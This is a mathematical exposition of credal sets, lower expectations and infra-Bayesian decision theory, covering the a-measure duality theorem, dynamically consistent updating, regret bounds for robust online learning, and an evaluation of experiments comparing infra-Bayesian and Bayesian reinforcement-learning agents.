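If f ≥ 0, then ℓ(f) ≥ L(f) ≥ 0, so ℓ is positive. Also ℓ(1) ≥ L(1) = 1 and −ℓ(1) = ℓ(−1) ≥ L(−1) = −1, so ℓ(1) = 1. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, ℓ is the expectation under a probability measure μ. Then μ belongs to K and satisfies μ(f₀) = L(f₀), which completes the proof. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Peng and Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hahn–Banach theorem in the same way, but for upper expectations, which are subadditive.

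A larger credal set has a smaller lower expectation. The largest credal set, K = ΔX, corresponds to L(f) = min f and represents the belief of an agent that knows nothing. K contains a single measure exactly when L is linear, and in that case the correspondence reduces to the Riesz–Markov theorem.

Countably many numbers are enough to describe a credal set. Let u₁, u₂, … be dense in C(X). The inequalities μ(uₙ) ≥ L(uₙ) alone define K, since both sides of μ(f) ≥ L(f) are continuous in f. Caprio and colleagues also characterise the sequences b₁, b₂, … that can occur as the lower expectations of u₁, u₂, …. The condition is Walley's notion of coherence: for all non-negative weights and all choices of finitely many indices, the function

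s₁(uᵢ − bᵢ) + … + s_m(uⱼ − bⱼ) − s₀(u_k − b_k)

must be at least 0 somewhere on X. If it were negative everywhere, buying u_k at the price b_k would always be better than a combination of purchases that the agent already accepts, so b_k would be too low. With s₀ = 0, the condition excludes a certain loss.

### Preferences and countable additivity

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived the minimum over a set of measures from axioms about preferences. Besides standard conditions such as transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, they assume two things:

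- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same constant payoff, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes an equal mixture of them at least as much as either.

Certainty independence applies only to mixtures with constant options, whereas classical expected utility theory requires independence for mixtures with any option. Certainty independence implies that the functional representing the preferences is homogeneous and that adding a constant to an option adds the same constant to its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the functional is superadditive.

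The coin illustrates the second axiom. A bet that pays 5/3 on heads and a bet that pays 1 on tails both have lower expectation 0.5. An equal mixture of the two pays 5/6 on heads and 1/2 on tails, and its lower expectation is 0.3·5/6 + 0.7·1/2 = 0.6. The mixture is better because it depends less on the unknown bias.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the closed convex set of measures is unique, unless the agent is indifferent between all options. Their measures are only finitely additive, because they evaluate bounded measurable functions on an arbitrary set of states. Walley's general theory does not require countable additivity either. Peng shows that countable additivity holds if the upper expectations of functions that decrease to 0 at every point converge to 0. For continuous functions on a compact space, Dini's theorem guarantees this convergence, since the upper expectation of a function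 is at most its norm.

### Why functions must come before events

The probabilities of events determine a single measure, but lower probabilities do not determine a credal set, even when there are only three outcomes.

Let K₁ be the convex hull of the six measures obtained by arranging the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in every possible order. Let K₂ be the convex hull of only three of them, the cyclic shifts

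(1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/3).

In a plot of all probability measures on three outcomes, K₁ is a hexagon and K₂ is the triangle formed by every other corner of it. In both sets, each outcome has a minimum probability of 1/6 and a maximum of 1/2, so any two outcomes together have a minimum probability of 1/2. The two credal sets therefore give every event the same lower probability.

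A payoff of 0, 1 and 2 on the three outcomes, respectively, has a lower expectation of 2/3 under K₁, attained at the measure (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), which is not in K₂. The three corners of K₂ give this payoff expected values of 4/3, 5/6 and 5/6, so its lower expectation under K₂ is 5/6.

Under a single measure, the expected payoff is the probability of receiving at least 1 plus the probability of receiving 2. The smallest values of these two probabilities are 1/2 and 1/6, which sum to 2/3. The hexagon contains a measure that attains both minima. In the triangle, only (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) attains the first minimum and only (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) attains the second.

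Adding up lower probabilities in this way gives the Choquet integral of the payoff. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, show that it is never greater than the lower expectation. They also state that the two are equal if the lower probability P is 2-monotone, meaning that

P(A ∪ B) + P(A ∩ B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) for all events A and B.

The lower probability in this example is 2-monotone, but the Choquet integral is 2/3, whereas the lower expectation under K₂ is 5/6. The two are equal if the credal set also contains every measure that gives each event at least its lower probability, which is true of K₁ but not K₂.

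Peng notes that replacing a nonlinear expectation by the values it gives to events generally loses information. Walley's theory likewise starts with prices for functions and treats lower probabilities as a special case. With two outcomes no information is lost, because the lower probabilities of heads and tails determine the two ends of the range for p.

Events can also suffice for credal sets of a special form. Suppose three labels have plausibilities 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and K contains every measure that gives each event at most the plausibility of its most plausible label. Caprio and colleagues show that K consists of the measures that give the first label probability at least 0.6 and the first two together at least 0.9. Such sets arise in conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces nested sets of plausible labels.

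### Limits of credal sets

To measure the distance between two credal sets K and K′, we use the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance W between their members. The Hausdorff distance between K and K′ is the smallest r such that every member of each set lies within distance r of some member of the other. Caprio and colleagues prove that this equals

the largest value of |L_K(f) − L_K′(f)| over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

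For the coin, let heads and tails be at distance 1. The ranges [0.3, 0.5] and [0.35, 0.6] for the probability of heads are then at Hausdorff distance 0.1. Their lower probabilities differ by 0.05 for heads and by 0.1 for tails.

One direction of the formula has a short proof. If the Hausdorff distance is r and μ is a measure in K that minimises μ(f), then some ν in K′ satisfies ν(f) ≤ μ(f) + r, so L_K′(f) ≤ L_K(f) + r. Exchanging K and K′ gives L_K(f) ≤ L_K′(f) + r.

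For the other direction, take μ in K. Its distance from K′ is the minimum over ν in K′ of the maximum over f of ν(f) − μ(f). We can exchange the minimum and the maximum by a minimax theorem, because K′ and the set of 1-Lipschitz functions that vanish at some fixed point are both compact and convex. The distance is therefore the maximum over f of L_K′(f) − μ(f), which is at most the maximum of L_K′(f) − L_K(f).

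It follows that credal sets Kₙ converge to K in the Hausdorff distance exactly when

L_Kₙ(f) converges to L_K(f) for every continuous f.

If the Hausdorff distances converge to 0, the lower expectations converge for every Lipschitz function. Lipschitz functions are dense in the continuous functions, and |L(f) − L(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖ for every lower expectation L, so the lower expectations converge for every continuous function. Conversely, suppose they do. For any ε > 0, there are finitely many 1-Lipschitz functions such that every 1-Lipschitz function is within ε of one of them, up to an additive constant. Since L(f + c) = L(f) + c for every constant c, convergence for these finitely many functions, for each ε, implies uniform convergence over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so the Hausdorff distances converge to 0.

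Convergence of lower probabilities does not imply convergence of lower expectations, even on a finite space. A sequence that alternates between the hexagon K₁ and the triangle K₂ has constant lower probabilities, but the lower expectation of the payoff (0, 1, 2) alternates between 2/3 and 5/6.

The space of credal sets is compact. Any sequence of credal sets has a subsequence whose lower expectations converge for every continuous function, by a diagonal argument like the one for single measures. The limiting functional also has the four properties, since each is an equation or inequality between finitely many values. It is therefore the lower expectation of a credal set, by the correspondence, and the subsequence converges to that set.

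For example, suppose an agent knows only that a catastrophe will not happen during the first n steps. Its credal set Kₙ consists of all measures under which the first n symbols are 0 with probability 1. As n grows, these sets shrink to a single measure, the point mass at 000…. The Hausdorff distance from Kₙ to the limit is γⁿ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.9 and n = 44. But as with single beliefs, the limit can overstate safety, since the lower probability that the catastrophe never happens is 0 under every Kₙ and 1 in the limit.

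### Choosing a policy against the worst environment

In infra-Bayesianism, a credal set can describe what an agent does not know about its environment. Let 𝓔 be a set of environments with finitely many actions and observations. A deterministic policy π produces one measure on histories in each environment. Let Λ(π) be the closed convex hull of these measures. The theory calls Λ a crisp causal law, where "crisp" indicates that its values are credal sets. The agent chooses a policy to maximise the lower expected utility

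V(π) = L_{Λ(π)}(u).

Infra-Bayesian texts often state this rule as minimising the upper expectation of a loss, which is equivalent to maximising the lower expectation of u = 1 − loss.

The map Λ is continuous. If policies πₙ converge to π, then for any T they eventually choose the same actions as π on every history shorter than T, because there are finitely many such histories. For all large n, the expected values of a 1-Lipschitz function under πₙ and π therefore differ by at most γᵀ in each environment, as we saw when taking limits of beliefs. This bound does not depend on the environment, so it also holds for the lower expectations, and the Hausdorff distance between Λ(πₙ) and Λ(π) is at most γᵀ.

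V is therefore continuous for every continuous utility. Since the set of policies is compact, an optimal policy exists. The earlier bound of γᵀ on the loss from following an optimal policy for only T steps also holds for lower expected utility.

The existence result still holds when the utility u_π depends continuously on the policy. If u_πₙ converges uniformly to u_π, replacing u_πₙ by u_π changes the lower expectation by at most ‖u_πₙ − u_π‖, and the remaining difference tends to zero because Λ is continuous.

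These results require the weak-* topology. One infra-Bayesian tutorial introduces the Hausdorff distance based on total variation before it states that Λ is continuous, but the proof uses weak-* convergence, and Λ need not be continuous under total variation. Suppose there is a single environment, which only records the agent's actions. Let π always choose action 0, and let πₙ choose 0 for n steps and 1 from then on. The policies πₙ converge to π. Λ(π) contains only the point mass at 000…, and Λ(πₙ) contains only the point mass at 0ⁿ111…. The total variation distance between these point masses is 1 for every n, while their distance W is γⁿ.

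Using total variation to define closed sets would also break the correspondence. On the unit interval, the measures that assign probability 0 to the point 0 form a convex set that is closed in total variation. For every continuous f, the greatest lower bound of μ(f) over this set is min f, the same as over ΔX, so two different sets would correspond to the same functional.

Restricting agents to deterministic policies matters more for lower expectations than for ordinary ones. If an agent must guess a bit it knows nothing about, the lower expectation of its accuracy is 0 for either fixed guess but ½ for a fair random guess. We can include randomisation by treating the choice of a random device as an action and the device's output as part of the observation. The set of environments can then include some in which the device is biased.

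An agent may also be uncertain which causal law is correct. If it gives the laws Λ₁, Λ₂, … prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … that add up to 1, and its utility lies between 0 and 1, it can maximise the weighted average of the values Vᵢ(π). This average is also continuous, so an optimal policy exists.

Such a policy also learns, provided learning is possible. The regret of π under Λᵢ is the largest possible value of Vᵢ minus Vᵢ(π). Suppose we can choose a policy for each γ so that the regret under every law converges to 0 as γ approaches 1. The average regret of these policies also converges to 0, because finitely many laws carry all but a small part of the prior weight. A policy that maximises the average value minimises the average regret, so its average regret R converges to 0 as well. Its regret under Λᵢ is at most R/ζᵢ, so it converges to 0 for every law with positive weight.

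### Credal sets as hypotheses in online learning

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses credal sets as hypotheses for an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and observes an outcome. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) of outcome distributions to each action a. In each round, the outcome may be drawn from any distribution in M(a), and the distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis can therefore be correct without describing the environment completely. For instance, a household robot could use precise probabilities for the movement of objects and credal sets for the behaviour of people.

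Over T rounds, the regret is

T·(the largest lower expected reward of any action) − (the expected total reward),

in the worst case over nature's choices. This is a less demanding standard than the best action in hindsight. Suppose one action pays 0.35 for certain and another pays 1 if the coin with 0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.5 lands heads. The best lower expectation is 0.35, so an agent that always takes the certain payment has no regret, even if p is 0.5 in every round and the bet would have earned more. If the agent's hypotheses also include the range 0.45 ≤ p ≤ 0.5, low regret under that hypothesis requires an average reward of nearly 0.45. Competing with the best action in hindsight can be far harder: Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which the regret under that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

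To compare hypotheses, they use the one-sided Hausdorff distance, with the Hellinger distance between measures in place of W. The distance from K to K′ is the largest distance from any member of K to the nearest member of K′. It is 0 if K is contained in K′, even when K′ is much larger. This asymmetry is appropriate because the data may come from only some of the distributions that the true hypothesis allows.

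For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, they obtain a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). But their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, find a case that an agent can also solve in polynomial time. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. For each action, a hypothesis constrains the mean outcome with linear equations, and the credal set contains every distribution whose mean satisfies them. The lower expected reward is then the smallest reward over the permitted means.

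The algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, provided the solutions of the equations stay away from tangency to the outcome ball. No algorithm can improve on this rate, since the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, in which the mean reward is an unknown linear function of the action. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard. The agent can achieve low regret without identifying the true hypothesis. If nature uses only some of the permitted means, the agent may never discover the others, but they do not affect its rewards.

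## Adding weights and offsets: the infra-Bayesian duality

In the previous section, agents chose a policy at the start and kept to it. An agent that chooses again after an observation needs a way to update its credal set. If it conditions each measure separately, it may abandon a plan it preferred before the observation, even though the plan already took that observation into account. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by giving each measure a weight and an offset. The resulting beliefs correspond to concave functionals on continuous functions, just as credal sets correspond to lower expectations.

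### Conditioning each measure separately

Let a credal set consist of two measures and their mixtures. The first measure gives an event A probability 0.8, and the second gives it probability 0.2. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the two measures conditioned on A. If A does not occur, the agent receives 0.5 whatever it does. If A occurs, it receives the payoff of one of two options:

| | Expected payoff under μ₁ | Expected payoff under μ₂ |
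|---|---|---|
| Option f | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Option f′ | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Before the observation, f has expected payoffs 0.8·0.3 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.34 and 0.2·0.9 + 0.8·0.5 = 0.58 under the two measures, so its lower expectation is 0.34. The expected payoffs of f′ are 0.5 and 0.42, so its lower expectation is 0.42. The agent therefore plans to take f′ if A occurs. But after A occurs and the agent conditions both measures on A, the lower expectation is 0.3 for f and 0.1 for f′, so the agent switches to f.

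Conditioning has discarded the fact that A was four times as likely under the first measure as under the second. It has also discarded how much of the expected payoff came from outside A. Under the second measure, f′ does badly when A occurs, but that hardly matters in advance, because 0.4 of the expected payoff comes from when A does not occur.

The second piece of information matters even when both measures give the observation the same probability. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". An agent that always says "tails" has expected rewards of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. An agent that always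 names the side that came up has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25. Saying "tails" when the coin lands heads therefore has the better worst case. But an agent that conditions both environments on the coin landing heads is indifferent, because each answer then earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

Economists have studied this problem for decades. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler defined maximum likelihood rules, which keep only the measures that gave the observed event the highest probability. In the first example, such a rule keeps μ₁ and correctly chooses f′. However, it would also choose an option with expected payoff 0.6 under μ₁ and 0 under μ₂ over f′, even though that option's lower expectation in advance was only 0.40. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) axiomatises a compromise that conditions all sufficiently plausible measures. This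 rule also allows reversals, which the paper defends by arguing that the agent has learned something about which measures to trust.

Some price is unavoidable. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) recalls that no general update rule for such preferences can satisfy both of these conditions:

- Dynamic consistency: the plan that was best before the observation is still best after it.
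- Consequentialism: the agent updates its belief in the same way whatever decision it faces.

We can avoid the reversal by restricting the credal sets. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that conditioning every measure is dynamically consistent if the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining the probability of A from one member with the conditional measures from others always gives a member of the set. To make the set in the example rectangular, we would have to add a measure that gives A probability 0.8 and has μ₂ as its conditional measure. The lower expectation of f′ before conditioning then falls to 0.8·0.1 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.18, and the agent prefers f both before and after conditioning. Adding this measure changes the agent's original belief, which infra-Bayesianism avoids by giving up consequentialism instead.

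### Updating a-measures

An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair (m, b) of a finite non-negative measure m and a number b ≥ 0. It values a function f at m(f) + b. The total mass of m is its weight, and b is its offset. A set B of a-measures values f at

E(f) = the greatest lower bound of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in B.

A credal set is the case where every weight is 1 and every offset is 0.

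To update on A, we keep the part of each measure that lies in A, without rescaling it, and add the expected payoff from outside A to the offset. In the first example, the two measures become

(0.8·μ₁, 0.1) and (0.2·μ₂, 0.4),

since 0.2·0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8·0.5 = 0.4. These pairs give f and f′ the same values as before the observation, 0.34 and 0.42, so the agent still prefers f′.

Next, we normalise so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1. At present E(0) is the smaller of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.1, and E(1) is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from each offset and dividing everything by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 gives

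(1.6·μ₁, 0) and (0.4·μ₂, 0.6).

The value of f is now 0.48 and the value of f′ is 0.64. Normalising subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number, so it cannot change the ranking.

The same procedure works for the continuous likelihood functions ℓ that we met earlier. If g is the payoff when the observation does not occur, the updated functional is

E′(f) = (E(ℓf + (1 − ℓ)g) − E((1 − ℓ)g))/P, where P = E(ℓ + (1 − ℓ)g) − E((1 − ℓ)g).

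For a single probability measure, g adds the same constant to every term, and the constant cancels. P is then the probability of the observation, and the formula is Bayes' rule. However, g affects the result for a set of measures. The table repeats the first example with different payoffs outside A.

| Payoff outside A | Updated a-measures | Value of f | Value of f′ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4·μ₁, 0) and (μ₂, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
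| 0.5 | (1.6·μ₁, 0) and (0.4·μ₂, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (μ₁, 0) and (0.25·μ₂, 0.75) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

When the agent gets nothing outside A, the worst case is the measure under which A was unlikely, and the choice depends mostly on μ₂. When it gets the maximum payoff outside A, the worst case is the measure under which A was likely, and the update resembles the maximum likelihood rule, though μ₂ still has some effect. P measures how much the agent has at stake in the observed event, given what it would receive otherwise, so it is a probability only in a loose sense.

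If P = 0, the update fails, just as Bayes' rule fails for events of probability 0. The worst-case value is then the same whatever the agent does after the observation.

### Signed measures and upper completion

Different sets of a-measures can define the same functional E. To get a one-to-one correspondence, we need to choose one set for each functional, and the natural choice is the largest. Infra-Bayesianism was originally developed only for payoffs between 0 and 1, so we can add a pair to B without changing E if its value on every continuous function f with 0 ≤ f ≤ 1 is at least E(f).

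An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) of a finite signed measure m and a number b that is at least the total mass of m's negative part. These are exactly the pairs with m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every continuous function f with values between 0 and 1. The upper completion of B is the set of all sums of a member of B and an sa-measure. Adding an sa-measure never lowers the value of such an f, so the minimum over the upper completion is the same as the minimum over B.

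Suppose, for example, that B contains only (δ₀, 0), where δ₀ is the point mass at 0 on the unit interval. The pair (δ₁, 1) assigns f the value f(1) + 1, which is never less than f(0), so it belongs to the largest set. We must add (δ₁ − δ₀, 1) to (δ₀, 0) to get this pair. That term is an sa-measure but not an a-measure, so adding only a-measures would leave (δ₁, 1) out.

A minimal point of B is a member that does not equal another member plus an sa-measure. In a closed set, every member is a minimal point plus an sa-measure, so the minimal points alone determine the value of every function. We therefore need the signed measures to describe the largest set, but not to calculate with it.

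### The duality

Let X be a compact metric space. An infradistribution is a non-empty, closed, convex and upper-complete set B of sa-measures whose minimal points are a-measures and for which E is uniformly continuous, with E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1.

The duality theorem states that the map from B to E is a one-to-one correspondence between infradistributions and the functionals on continuous functions with values in [0,1] that are concave, monotone, uniformly continuous and normalised in this sense. To recover the set from the functional, we take

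B = all pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ E(f) for every continuous f between 0 and 1.

The properties on the two sides match as follows.

| Set of sa-measures | Functional |
|---|---|
| Convex | Concave |
| Minimal points are a-measures | Monotone |
| Minimal points have bounded weights | Lipschitz |
| Some offsets are arbitrarily close to 0, and the smallest weight plus offset is 1 | E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 |
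| All minimal points have weight 1 and offset 0 | Lower expectation of a credal set |
| The only minimal point is (μ, 0), with μ a probability measure | Linear |

The last row is the Riesz–Markov theorem. In the first row, the greatest lower bound of the functions m(f) + b is concave even if B is not convex. Requiring B to be convex ensures that only one set corresponds to each functional.

The formula recovers B because every pair (m₀, b₀) outside B fails its test. Since continuous functions are the weak-* continuous functionals on measures, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a continuous function φ and a number s such that m₀(φ) + sb₀ is less than the greatest lower bound of m(φ) + sb over B. B is upper complete, so we can add any multiple of an sa-measure to one of its members, and m(φ) + sb would have no lower bound on B if it were negative for some sa-measure. It is therefore non-negative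 for every sa-measure. Applying this to (δₓ, 0) gives φ(x) ≥ 0, and applying it to (−δₓ, 1) gives φ(x) ≤ s. So s is positive, f = φ/s has values between 0 and 1, and m₀(f) + b₀ < E(f), which means the pair fails the test. This argument also shows why sa-measures are the right pairs to add when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

In the other direction, we start with a functional E and must find pairs (m, b) whose values at a given f₀ come arbitrarily close to E(f₀). The argument is the same as for concave valuations of lotteries, with measures and functions exchanged. For any v > E(f₀), a hyperplane separates (f₀, v) from the pairs (f, t) with t ≤ E(f). The hyperplane cannot be vertical, since (f₀, E(f₀)) lies directly below (f₀, v), so it is the graph of a continuous linear functional plus a constant b. The functional is integration against a signed measure m. The pair (m, b) satisfies m(f) +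 b ≥ E(f) for every f, and m(f₀) + b < v.

It remains to show that monotonicity removes the negative parts. Let (m, b) be any pair in B, and let m⁺ and m⁻ be the positive and negative parts of m, so that m = m⁺ − m⁻. Given f, choose a continuous function f′ ≥ f with values in [0,1] that is close to 1 where m is negative and close to f where m is positive, apart from a set of small mass. Then

m⁺(f) − m⁻(1) + b ≈ m(f′) + b ≥ E(f′) ≥ E(f),

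and the error in the approximation can be as small as we like. So (m⁺, b − m⁻(1)) also belongs to B. The original pair is the sum of this one and the sa-measure (−m⁻, m⁻(1)), so it can only be minimal if m⁻ = 0. Taking f = 0 shows that the remaining offset is not negative.

### The Legendre–Fenchel transform

For each measure m, the recovery formula requires an offset of at least

c(m) = the least upper bound of E(f) − m(f) over all f.

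We can then write E(f) as the greatest lower bound of m(f) + c(m) over all m. Apart from changes of sign, c is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of E. *Enrichment and the Legendre–Fenchel Transform I* (Willerton, 2014) describes this transform as a duality between convex functions on a vector space and convex functions on its dual, which physicists use to switch between the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian descriptions of a system. In infra-Bayesianism, the vector space is C(X) and its dual is the space of signed measures.

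We can draw the transform if X has only one point. A function is then a single number t between 0 and 1, and an a-measure (λ, b) is the straight line λt + b. The updated belief from the first example gives a constant payoff t the value

E(t) = the smaller of 1.6t and 0.4t + 0.6.

The two lines meet at t = 0.5, where E(t) = 0.8. A line of slope 1 lies on or above the graph exactly when its intercept is at least 0.3, so c(1) = 0.3. The line t + 0.3 is halfway between the other two and touches the graph only at the corner. Each weight is the slope of a line on or above the graph, and c gives the lowest intercept that line can have.

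This example also shows that an infradistribution need not value a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 at 0.5. Whereas a lower expectation gives a price, E(t) measures where the guaranteed payoff t lies between the worst and best outcomes still available. Because of the corner, E(t) is not linear in t.

The functional E(t) = √t is not Lipschitz. It is concave, increasing and uniformly continuous, with E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, but its tangents become arbitrarily steep near 0, like those of the entropy function earlier. The weights of the minimal points are therefore unbounded. The general definition allows such functionals because they can be uniform limits of Lipschitz ones.

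### Pushforwards, mixtures and repeated updates

Many operations on beliefs have one-line definitions in terms of functionals. If p is a continuous map from X to another compact metric space Y, the pushforward of E is the belief about p(x) given by

(p∗E)(f) = E(f∘p), where (f∘p)(x) = f(p(x)).

Composing with p preserves order, mixtures and constants, so p∗E is again concave, monotone and normalised. To get the corresponding set, we push each measure forward and keep its offset. If p is not surjective, we must then take the upper completion again.

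A mixture of hypotheses E₁, E₂, … with prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … that add up to 1 is

E(f) = ζ₁E₁(f) + ζ₂E₂(f) + ….

The corresponding set contains every average we can form by choosing one pair from each hypothesis. Suppose that under one hypothesis a coin lands heads with probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and under another with probability between 0.6 and 0.8. If the agent gives each hypothesis weight ½, a bet that pays 1 on heads has value ½·0.3 + ½·0.6 = 0.45. If it has no weights for the hypotheses, it must use the convex hull of the two sets' union, and the value falls to 0.3. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

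Mixing and then pushing forward gives the same result as pushing forward and then mixing, because both give f the value ζ₁E₁(f∘p) + ζ₂E₂(f∘p) + …. A direct proof for sets of sa-measures takes much more work, because it requires checking the closure and upper completion at each stage.

The functional form also makes repeated updates simple. If the payoff g stays the same, updating on ℓ and then on ℓ′ is equivalent to a single update on the product ℓℓ′, since

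ℓ(ℓ′f + (1 − ℓ′)g) + (1 − ℓ)g = ℓℓ′f + (1 − ℓℓ′)g.

Finally, to update a mixture, let Eᵢ′ be the updated version of Eᵢ, and let Pᵢ be the value of P for Eᵢ. The numerator in the update formula is the sum of ζᵢPᵢEᵢ′(f), and the denominator is the sum of ζᵢPᵢ. So the agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by Pᵢ, as in Bayes' rule. A hypothesis with Pᵢ = 0 drops out. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a meteor will kill the agent whatever it does. This hypothesis adds the same constant to the value of every policy, so the agent can choose as if that hypothesis were false. A hypothesis in which the worst case still depends on the agent's choices influences those choices in proportion to its weight and to how much they matter under it.

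### What is new, and how the definition has changed

Sets of probability measures were already familiar from imprecise probability, and Peng had built analogues of much of probability theory on nonlinear expectations. Infra-Bayesianism's developers arrived at similar ideas independently and found this work later. They regard the basic theorems about sets of sa-measures as elementary and probably known in convex analysis. They claim novelty for the additional data that make updating dynamically consistent, and for the treatment of environments, which connects the theory to reinforcement learning. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy also emphasises that concepts such as regret bounds carry over to the imprecise setting.

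The first of these claims needs qualification. According to *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff axiomatised dynamically consistent update rules for sets of measures in 2007 by giving up consequentialism. The infra-Bayesian rule also gives up consequentialism, since it depends on g. A-measures add a way to store the information needed for later decisions in the belief itself, so the agent can update again without returning to its original credal set.

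The definition of an infradistribution has changed since then. The second version evaluates all continuous functions, including those with values outside [0,1]. The only pairs that are non-negative on all of them are (0, b) with b ≥ 0, so upper completion just means raising the offset, and signed measures are no longer needed. A later version drops normalisation and requires only E(0) ≥ 0 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which limits the weights of minimal points to 1. In the first example, (0.8·μ₁, 0.1) and (0.2·μ₂, 0.4) satisfy this definition without rescaling, while the normalised pair (1.6·μ₁, 0) violates it. Theorems from different stages of the theory therefore may not apply to the same objects. On spaces that are not compact, the duality needs a further continuity condition.

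More recent work often does not use a-measures. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that the developers now recommend, presents the theory through credal sets. The simplest learner that Kosoy and Pathak describe keeps an ellipsoid containing the average outcomes it has seen, and enlarges it when a new average falls outside. It never conditions a credal set. An agent does not need an update rule for sets of measures if it can choose its whole policy in advance or learns in some other way.

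### A reinforcement-learning agent with a-measures

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a-measures for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. An infradistribution contains infinitely many pairs, but the agent stores only the minimal points that are not mixtures of other minimal points, much as a polygon can be stored as a list of its corners. Before normalisation, the update is linear in (m, b), so it maps line segments to line segments and creates no new corners. At each step, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, follows the one with the highest value, and updates its stored pairs.

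The first experiment tested the linear case on four two-armed bandit problems, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed unknown probability and 0 otherwise. An agent with a single a-measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

In the second experiment, the probability of a reward can change at every step, within [0.3, 0.7] for arm 1 and [0.4, 0.8] for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. In the least favourable environment, this loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, whereas always pulling arm 1 can lose 0.5. Aryal and colleagues compare this agent with Bayesian agents, each certain that the probabilities lie at one corner of the permitted region, and some of these choose arm 1. They note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The experiment illustrates how a Bayesian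 agent's choice depends on its prior, but it does not test a-measures in particular, because an agent using a credal set would make the same choice.

The third experiment uses Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one opaque box or take it together with a transparent box that contains 1. The opaque box contains 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α > 0.55. The agent chose the better policy on each side of this threshold, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that computes the expected reward of whole policies from the same model would do equally well.

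The fourth experiment, a bandit with a trap, is the most informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior about which arm is better but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected loss compared with the best policy for the true world.

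| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

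With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent keeps pulling the trapped arm. Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current belief and acts as if it were true, barely helps, with a median regret of 595.2. The infra-Bayesian agent matches the Bayesian with the correct prior in risky worlds, but its caution leads to regret in safe ones. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. Once the agent learns which arm is better, it avoids that arm, so it never collects the evidence that would show the arm is safe.

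The size of the advantage depends on how wrong the Bayesian prior is. The regrets in risky worlds are consistent with a loss of 9.6 per pull of the trapped arm, which implies a catastrophe probability of 0.01 per pull. A Bayesian that knows which arm is better and gives the risky world probability q then expects 0.7 − 10q from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the trap when q exceeds 0.04. The experiment's prior of 0.01 is below this threshold, but a prior of 0.05 would be enough for the Bayesian to avoid the trap.

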